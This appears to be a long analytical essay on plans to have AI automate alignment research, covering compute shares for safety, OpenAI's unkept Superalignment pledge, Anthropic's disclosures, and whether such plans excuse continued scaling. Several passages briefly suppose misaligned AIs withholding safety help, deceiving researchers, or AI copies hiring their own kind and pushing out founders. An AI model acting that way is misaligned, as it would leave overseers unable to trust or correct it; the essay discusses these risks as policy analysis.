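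Even AI researchers doing pure theory would need chips to run on. Once AI does most of the research, a company will divide its labour largely by dividing its computing power, so how it allocates that power will matter more than how many safety staff it has.

### One hundred workers out of 100,000

Cotra told Wiblin that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they never moved much AI labour from capabilities to safety. She thought this because their plans didn't say what share they would move and competitors would be pressing hard. She considered it possible, but less likely, that alignment would turn out to be too hard, or that misaligned AIs would help with AI development but deliberately withhold help on safety.

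Her example was a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps only 100 work on safety. That might be more safety researchers than the company had before, so its leaders could truthfully report an increase. But the share would be only 0.1%, which would yield 100 researcher-years at human speed in a one-year window. A 5% share would yield 5,000 researcher-years, which would take the company 50 years at 0.1%.

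Delay could reduce the total further. Wiblin suggested that a company might spend much of a brief window debating whether to redirect its resources. If it took two months to decide, it would lose a third of the alignment work it could have done in a six-month window. Cotra agreed that large companies are bad at sudden changes, and wanted them to raise the share steadily as AI improves. A company that started at 6% and doubled the share every six months, for instance, would reach 48% after 18 months. It would have time to discover which work AI does badly before committing half its AI labour.

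She would also want companies to report the shares of human labour, AI labour and model training that go to safety. A legal minimum would be harder to enforce, since regulators would have to judge what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and more profitable, so a company could reach 50% partly by relabelling its existing work as safety research.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

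OpenAI made the only well-known promise of a specific share in 2023, when it pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Mowshowitz noted at the time that this wasn't the same as 20% of the computing power the company would have later. The difference turned out to be large, since OpenAI's computing fleet, measured by its power use, has tripled every year, according to Epoch AI.

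The team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. According to a source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the promise might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total computing power the first two readings would have come to if that total tripled each year from July 2023.

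| Reading | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 total each year | 20% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 total each year | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise on the most generous reading, the team would have had less than 1% of the company's computing power by the summer of 2026. A pledge covering the period of human-level AI would have to be for a share of whatever computing power the company has at the time, since both its stock of chips and its AI workforce could grow very quickly.

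Six people familiar with the work of OpenAI's team told Kahn that it never received anything near 20%. The company reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish its experiments on supervising a strong model with a weak one, but a source said the shortage of chips stopped more ambitious projects.

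Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received only 1–2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this came from the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work.

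A share of 1–2% is at or below what even the 5% reading would provide. It fits only the reading that left most of the computing power until the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team within its first year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sources told Kahn that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to get it more computing power.

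Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, describes OpenAI's explanation that it was bringing these researchers into its wider research organisation. That could help them influence the models OpenAI builds. It also makes their share of resources harder to measure, because outsiders can't tell safety work from ordinary development.

The episode is a single case, and OpenAI's leaders didn't yet believe they had human-level AI, but it is the closest test so far of whether a company will reserve computing power for alignment under pressure from competitors. OpenAI made its promise publicly, to a team led by one of its founders, and the promise still lasted less than a year.

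### What companies disclose now

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

These figures cover one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. The 6% is a share of the computing power budgeted for research, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, would be smaller. If research used half of the total, for example, safety would have 3%.

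For bootstrapping, the most important number is the share of AI-led research that was about safety, which can't be calculated from the two percentages. If that share was also 6%, AI-led safety research used only about 0.7% of the research budget. The real figure could be much higher, since Anthropic has been testing automated alignment researchers, or lower if the company uses AI mainly to speed up development.

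In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these from inside the company. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. Outside checks would make the figures much more credible, particularly if the evaluators could also check what Anthropic classes as safety. But the 6% is a measurement rather than a commitment, so Anthropic could still lower that share.

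OpenAI has reported that its new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power used (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a task that used 100 units now uses 120, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. This figure is easy to mistake for a new version of OpenAI's old pledge, but monitoring isn't research into how to align the next system. It can, however, help people use an AI researcher safely, and so keep the window open.

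Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%, and outsiders can't work one out from the companies' total computing capacity. Epoch AI found that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but Google DeepMind can use only some of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can convert its 6% into a number of chips either.

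Estimates for the whole industry are rougher and lower. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, puts investment in capabilities at about 100 times investment in alignment, which would give alignment about 1%. Anthropic's figure implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, but it covers computing power at one company and includes safety work other than alignment. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that everyone working on AI safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

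Giving alignment research a larger share would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals did the same at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that in September 2026 the three companies had been talking for several weeks about coordinating on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they didn't need an exemption from competition law to do this. But if all three gave alignment a large share, that would partly be a joint slowdown, which the talks did not seem to cover.

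### Buying alignment research from outside

Funders could add to alignment research by paying for AI labour themselves. Cotra told Wiblin that more than 80% of her organisation's grant money went to people's salaries, and that within a few years most of it might go to running AIs instead. Wiblin raised the possibility of keeping billions of dollars ready for the start of an intelligence explosion.

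A funder would first need access to good enough models. A company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself, and if it sold access, the price would depend on how much it wanted the chips for its own research. Cotra suggested that funders could protect themselves against rising prices by investing in chip companies, or by buying chips and renting them out until needed. They would still need a developer's permission to run its latest models on those chips. She expects access to be easiest at the start, when the leading companies are close together and competing for customers.

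Current funding for independent alignment research is small compared with what a developer could spend internally. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant would buy about 25 years of full-time work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for a human researcher. At $4 an hour for their AI agents, it would buy about 940 years, though only of research that such agents can do. The New Yorker valued the computing power that OpenAI had promised to its Superalignment team at potentially more than $1 billion, over 130 times the grant.

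### How much the share matters

The table shows how long the company with 100,000 AI workers would take to produce 5,000 researcher-years of alignment work at each share.

| Share for alignment | Where the figure comes from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cotra's example of failure | 50 years |
| 1% | Roughly Dickens's estimate for the industry | 5 years |
| 6% | All safety work at Anthropic in one week of July 2026 | 10 months |
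| 20% | OpenAI's pledge, if it had applied to current computing power | 3 months |
| 50% | A joint commitment that Wiblin suggested | 5 weeks |

The largest share going to alignment research is 500 times the smallest, while informed estimates of the window's length differ by a factor of about 80. Allowing for duplicated work reduces the factor of 500 to about 40, and steps that must happen in order would reduce it further. For much of the work, the share still matters about as much as the length. The share is also easier to influence, because a company can change its own without a treaty and without knowing how long the window will last.

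## Do bootstrapping plans mainly serve to justify continued scaling?

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and delivered far less, so it is reasonable to ask whether developers mean to carry out such plans at all. Some critics think the plans mainly serve to justify continued scaling. Their charge often combines three different claims:

- Developers are insincere: they don't believe in the plans or don't intend to follow them.
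- The plans work as permission: whatever developers intend, having a plan makes it easier for them to keep scaling.
- The plans are unsound: they would probably fail even if developers did their best.

Claims about developers' sincerity, a plan's effect on scaling, and its soundness need different evidence. Broken promises and sacrifices are evidence about whether developers are sincere. To show that a plan allows them to keep scaling, a critic has to show that they would have slowed down without it, or that governments would have made them. Whether the plan is sound depends on facts about AI, such as whether people can tell good AI-written research from bad, and those facts don't depend on who runs the companies.

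A plan can be sound even if the people proposing it have bad motives, just as a company that cares only about profit can still make a drug that works. But motives affect whether anyone carries the plan out. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of working if a company follows it, and a 30% chance that the company will. Its overall chance of success is 15%. If the company were 90% likely to follow it, that chance would be 45%. Proof that the company was insincere would be a good reason to ignore its assurances and make it follow the plan, but not necessarily to drop the plan.

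### What developers believe

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He thought many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them, but believed they had to build AI themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble", and wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

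Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he didn't accuse either of faking it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected a company to cut corners when under pressure to race. His account is therefore weak evidence of insincerity and better evidence that staff have found a reason to continue work that frightens them.

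Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was on the way. Someone using bootstrapping as a cover story would be unlikely to say this publicly. But his statement also shows that a person can sincerely fear AI and work on automated alignment research without believing that the research yet amounts to a plan for superintelligence.

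People on every side of the debate face suspicion about their motives. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Even so, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Alberto found that reactions to Amodei's first essay on slowing down ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to saying its proposal went nowhere near far enough.

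Alignment researchers also accuse one another of holding convenient beliefs. In one online discussion, a critic suggested that people believe ordinary machine-learning research will solve alignment because this lets them take well-paid, prestigious jobs at AI companies without feeling guilty. Someone replied that theorists' beliefs are convenient too, because they lead to enjoyable nonprofit jobs away from the competition of mainstream research. If people could have a self-serving motive for any position, pointing to motives can't show which position is right, and what people give up for their stated beliefs is better evidence.

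### How a plan can work as permission

Simon Lermen argued in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* that the main effect of bootstrapping plans may be to give people who advance AI's capabilities "a story to tell to worried people". He was responding to MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. MacAskill had objected that their argument skipped the period in which people could use vast amounts of AI labour to help align the next generation of models. Lermen thought that someone with no plan at all would also propose leaving alignment to AIs at some unspecified future time.

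In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects one argument for haste that people draw from such a plan. He uses "endgame safety" for work that people leave until just before, or even after, they build AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work has to wait. For example, nobody can check such a system's code for bugs before the code exists. But Byrnes argues that the need for such work is no reason to hurry, because the endgame will come sooner or later and people can do the work then. He compares bringing it forward by five years to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for five years, which would lose their useful work and gain nothing.

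A more careful version of the argument is that the endgame matters most and would go better if it came early, because fewer unused chips would have piled up and takeoff would be slower. Byrnes doubted both claims. Whether an early endgame would go better depends on guessing the order in which chips, algorithms and safety research will become bottlenecks, and he thought there was already far more computing power than a fast takeoff would need.

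One reader offered a different reason for an early endgame. If three companies had the strongest models and one of them cared mainly about safety, perhaps a third of all automated research would go to alignment. Two years later, with perhaps eight such companies, the share could fall to an eighth. That would be a real disadvantage of waiting if the safety-minded company devoted nearly all its AI labour to safety. But if every company devoted only the 6% that Anthropic reported, the overall share would be the same with eight companies as with three, so this would be no reason to hurry.

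Another reader objected that hardly anyone believes the simple argument for haste. Byrnes pointed to a comment under his essay as an example of someone who does, but had trouble finding others. Attributing the argument to AI companies without evidence would be unfair. Byrnes's reasoning is still useful because it shows that if some work has to be done late, that justifies preparing for the endgame but doesn't by itself justify reaching it sooner.

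Byrnes also criticises the idea of saving effort for the endgame because researchers will know more by then. New ideas can take years to win general acceptance after someone has worked them out. Delay will probably be harder to arrange once many governments and companies think a sprint could succeed. Researchers might see a model deceive them repeatedly without knowing how to stop it, or learn too late that they need to build a completely different kind of AI. Byrnes thinks people should do what they can now and plan for the rest.

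The main reply is that researchers need capable models to study. One of Byrnes's supporters granted that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment research would eventually have stalled. But Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can learn much more from them before they need stronger ones, which supports Byrnes's case against hurrying.

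### Everyone's own careful company

A company can also justify continued scaling by believing that it is more careful than its rivals. In some plans, a careful developer gets months ahead of its rivals, pauses, and puts its staff, money and AI into safety research. A reader of one such proposal worried that every company would think it was the careful one and treat that as another reason to advance. The reader also doubted that a company would know when to stop. The reply was that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to choose a reasonable moment, but that in practice a pause would be likely only after a lot of work on standards.

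The difficulty grows with the number of companies. Suppose four companies are close to the frontier and each has an 80% chance of pausing in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four pause in time is only 41%. A single company that misjudges when to pause could end the window for everyone, even if all four are sincere.

Staff at these companies mostly cite competition, not bootstrapping, as the reason for continuing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* notes that they didn't call for a pause. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI describing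 a deadly race in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

Lermen also believes that the vast majority of AI developers have no stated interest in putting resources into alignment. If that's true, most of them scale without any bootstrapping plan, so such plans can't be the main cause of scaling across the industry. Competition between companies and between countries would explain most of it anyway.

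The plan probably matters more to people who take the danger seriously. Being first is useful to a safety-minded company only if it can then make its AI safe. Staff who accept the argument for racing therefore need to believe there is a way to do that, and bootstrapping is the usual candidate. Coxon told Mills that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which sometimes felt excessive, could help justify pushing ahead. The claim that the plan serves to justify continued scaling is plausible for these employees, and perhaps for officials who would otherwise regulate sooner. But nobody has measured how many of them would have acted differently without the plan.

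### Would the plan work if people meant it?

Dickens thinks people can reject bootstrapping without studying the technical details. Companies that rely on it are admitting that they don't expect to solve alignment themselves. They propose to solve a problem that must be very hard, though nobody knows how hard, with a method nobody has ever used, and everyone could die if they fail. Dickens argues that people tend to underestimate problems they don't understand and overestimate methods they haven't tried, so it takes remarkable hubris to build human-level AI relying on this plan.

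He compares it to a moon programme that starts before anyone has invented metalworking. The engineers have only wooden rockets, which the fuel would burn up. They don't know what material they need or how to make it, but they feel encouraged because they have moved from maple to oak.

This is a good argument against confidence in bootstrapping, but a weaker one for any particular alternative, because nobody has enforced a worldwide halt on AI or solved alignment without AI's help either. Attempting a treaty does have the advantage that failure would usually leave people time to try something else. The moon programme's engineers also lose little by waiting, because they have no rivals whose wooden rockets could kill everyone.

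Lermen gives more specific reasons for doubt. For the plan to work, he argues, several things all have to be true:

1. Takeoff is slow enough to leave a usable window.
2. AI becomes good at alignment research well before it becomes dangerous or greatly speeds up capability research.
3. People can give it well-specified goals and verify the results.
4. A large amount of such work is enough to solve alignment.
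5. Nobody else builds dangerous AI in the meantime.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. If a determined government could raise the third and fifth to 90%, the chance of all five would rise to 28%. Multiplying may be too pessimistic, because the conditions are probably related. A slow takeoff, for example, would make several of the others easier to meet.

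MacAskill defends the first condition by arguing that recent progress in AI makes sudden large leaps look unlikely. Lermen replies that game-playing programs have passed human level at Go within days or hours, and that even a slow takeoff, as MacAskill conceives it, would take only months to years. On the fourth condition, Lermen compares alignment to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels can clear sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, progress will depend on breakthroughs that no number of human-level AIs can supply. He thinks sand over bedrock is more likely than sand alone.

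A commenter who shared Lermen's conclusion thought he had missed the best version of the plan. The commenter argued that people should judge whether a plan is good by assuming that a company or government has some lead and is really trying to make it work. On that standard, Lermen's complaint that most companies wouldn't use the time is evidence about the companies rather than the plan. Lermen accepted that some of his points were about what is realistically happening, but he still wanted supporters to explain why they expect to have the time.

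The commenter's own main objection was that separating good research from convincing mistakes would take so much skilled human labour that AI probably wouldn't make alignment research more than three times as fast. This objection is close to the earlier technical case against automated research, and it would apply equally to a company with perfect motives. It is the best reason to think bootstrapping is unsound.

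Lermen's second condition can also support the case for bootstrapping. Another commenter pointed out that if AI would otherwise speed up capability research first, people have a reason to start automating alignment research as soon as possible. Lermen agreed that AI could help with parts of the problem, and said he was mainly criticising the frontier companies that promote the plan, not independent groups.

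### When others will build it anyway

Dickens himself raises the counterargument that if a company doesn't build superintelligence by bootstrapping, a rival may build it with even worse methods, so a very risky plan could still be the least bad one. He thinks this is wrong but understands why people believe it.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much the careful company changes the race by joining it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 30% if a careful one does. If joining gives the careful company a 25% chance of being first, it cuts the overall risk by 5 percentage points (0.25 × 20). But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry, and if that haste adds more than 5 points of risk, joining makes things worse.

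Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy differently. He says the company's "Race to the Top" means adopting responsible practices that rivals then have to match, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. In the earlier example, getting rivals to adopt responsible practices could reduce the risk even when the careful company doesn't finish first.

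In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He thinks even the best company's practices are inadequate, in which case the race to the top does not justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, though he thinks the example is more powerful coming from the leader. Amodei's view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comment, after a White House accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". He has since agreed that the company could have handled this better.

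Dickens also objects to how companies present their plans. He wants them to state in every major proposal that the plan is frighteningly risky, that they would prefer to slow down, and that they would support a global halt until someone can prove superintelligence safe. Without such a statement, he argues, outsiders underestimate the problem and cooperation becomes harder. Companies then cite the lack of cooperation as their reason for continuing.

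By late 2026 companies had done some of this. Hubinger gave much of the warning, though as a personal statement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace and putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. But Amodei still calls stopping undesirable and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Dickens would probably see that as the same overconfidence, expressed more cautiously.

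### Hiring, and the value of a stated plan

Rohin Shah, who led Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety, denies that his company's plan is to have AI do its alignment homework. He thinks about AI help much as he does about hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent help he can get, including from those more competent than he is. Managers have to guard against new hires who might be disruptive or produce bad work that the managers can't recognise. Yet nobody would describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

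Kokotajlo extended the comparison to a nonprofit that hires ten thousand copies of one person, who thinks 50 times faster than anyone else, and puts some of them in charge of recruitment. If the copies turn out to be bad choices, they could hire more people like themselves and eventually push out the founders. Shah replied that human employees also mislead their managers, flatter them and cheat, and that developers have many more ways to control AI than employers have to control staff. But he agreed that the evidence so far shouldn't make people much less worried about scheming, because current AIs aren't capable enough for their behaviour to reveal much.

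His comparison is convincing while people still set the research agenda and judge the results, but much less so after a handoff, when the new hires are running the organisation. It also answers the permission claim only for a developer that could make progress on safety without the extra help. When critics asked Shah for his own plan for superintelligence, he suggested forecasting AI's abilities and risks some way ahead, working out how to deal with them, and repeating the process. That is a sensible way to do research, but it includes no rule for when to stop.

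Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that even a bad plan is worth publishing. They strongly supported OpenAI's decision to release *Our approach to alignment research*, which described its plan before it set up the Superalignment team, although they rejected the plan itself. Rob Bensinger, a colleague who wrote up their view, explained that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can find inconsistencies and notice when new evidence overturns an assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one, even in secret.

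Their argument helps distinguish a useful plan from a convenient excuse. Lermen complained that supporters of bootstrapping weren't specific enough to criticise properly. A vague promise that AI will solve alignment later is compatible with almost any decision to keep scaling. If a company instead names the research it will automate, the checks it will use and the results that would make it stop, outsiders can see when it departs from the plan.

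### What the assumed length can excuse

People can use either a brief or a long window as a reason for care or as an excuse.

| Assumption | Reason for care | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Brief window | There will be little time to correct mistakes, so prepare now and stop early | There is no time for outside checks or agreements, so get there first |
| Long window | There is time for small steps and independent criticism | Later AI will deal with the problem, so nothing has to change yet |

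Expecting human-level AI to last only briefly is usually a reason to stop scaling. If a company expects three months of human-level AI and the fast version of Carlsmith's sequence takes five, it has to complete two months of that work beforehand or stop for at least two months. A company that uses the forecast only to speed up ignores the need for this early work or pause.

The slow version of the sequence takes 26 months, so it fits easily into a five-year window. But if a company spends the first three years on capabilities because it thinks it has plenty of time, it will have only 24 months left, which is too short for the sequence even though its original forecast was right.

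A company could justify continued scaling by saying that it must hurry if human-level AI will last only briefly, or that it can fix problems later if the period will be long. If it would keep scaling either way, its forecast plays no part in the decision. Outsiders can check for this by asking the company in advance which forecast would make it slow down.

### Tests that outsiders can apply

An action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to take it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is 50% likely to be sincere. If a sincere company would accept a costly delay 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, seeing the company accept one should raise that probability to 75%. If both would sign a popular but vague declaration, a signature should leave it at 50%. Even strong evidence that a company is sincere wouldn't show that its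 plan is sound.

One test is whether a company fixes its stopping rules in advance. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't specify what evidence would convince the company. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to stop on its own. Amodei's defence, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that the company needs flexibility. That may be true, but the same flexibility would let an insincere company avoid stopping.

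Anthropic's new waiting period is easier to check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei said the delay could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

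Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a dangerous level, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Both totals are upper limits, because older models could continue capability research during each wait. The 14-day rule is therefore modest evidence of sincerity, but it would lengthen the window by less than three months.

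Published shares of labour and computing power are another test. Anthropic has disclosed its 6% figure, and according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, the company said any leading developer could regularly publish such measurements using a public method. One disclosure shows some openness, but a bootstrapping plan requires the share to rise as AI takes over more of the research, and a series of disclosures would show whether it does.

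Support for binding limits is harder to interpret, because a company can want regulation for selfish reasons. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that critics worry the proposed rules would protect Anthropic's lead from smaller competitors. A compulsory wait before using each new frontier model would mainly burden the leading companies, so their support for it is more convincing than support for paperwork that only large companies can afford.

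Companies' lobbying often reveals more than their essays do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Outsiders can now compare that statement with the bills Anthropic supports.

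The last test is whether a company accepts delays that cost it money. Answering Calvin's criticisms, Amodei said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, probably giving up a significant part of its lead of several months. He also said its filters against biological weapons are strict enough that competitors advertise their own looser ones. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. The delay and the filters are evidence of sincerity, but neither prevented Anthropic from using its models to build better ones. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to shelve a model it went on to develop further.

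A delay in training is more relevant to the charge about scaling. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up half its lead. It does face competitive pressure, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its decision then will test the charge better than the announcement did, especially if the company explains what progress it required.
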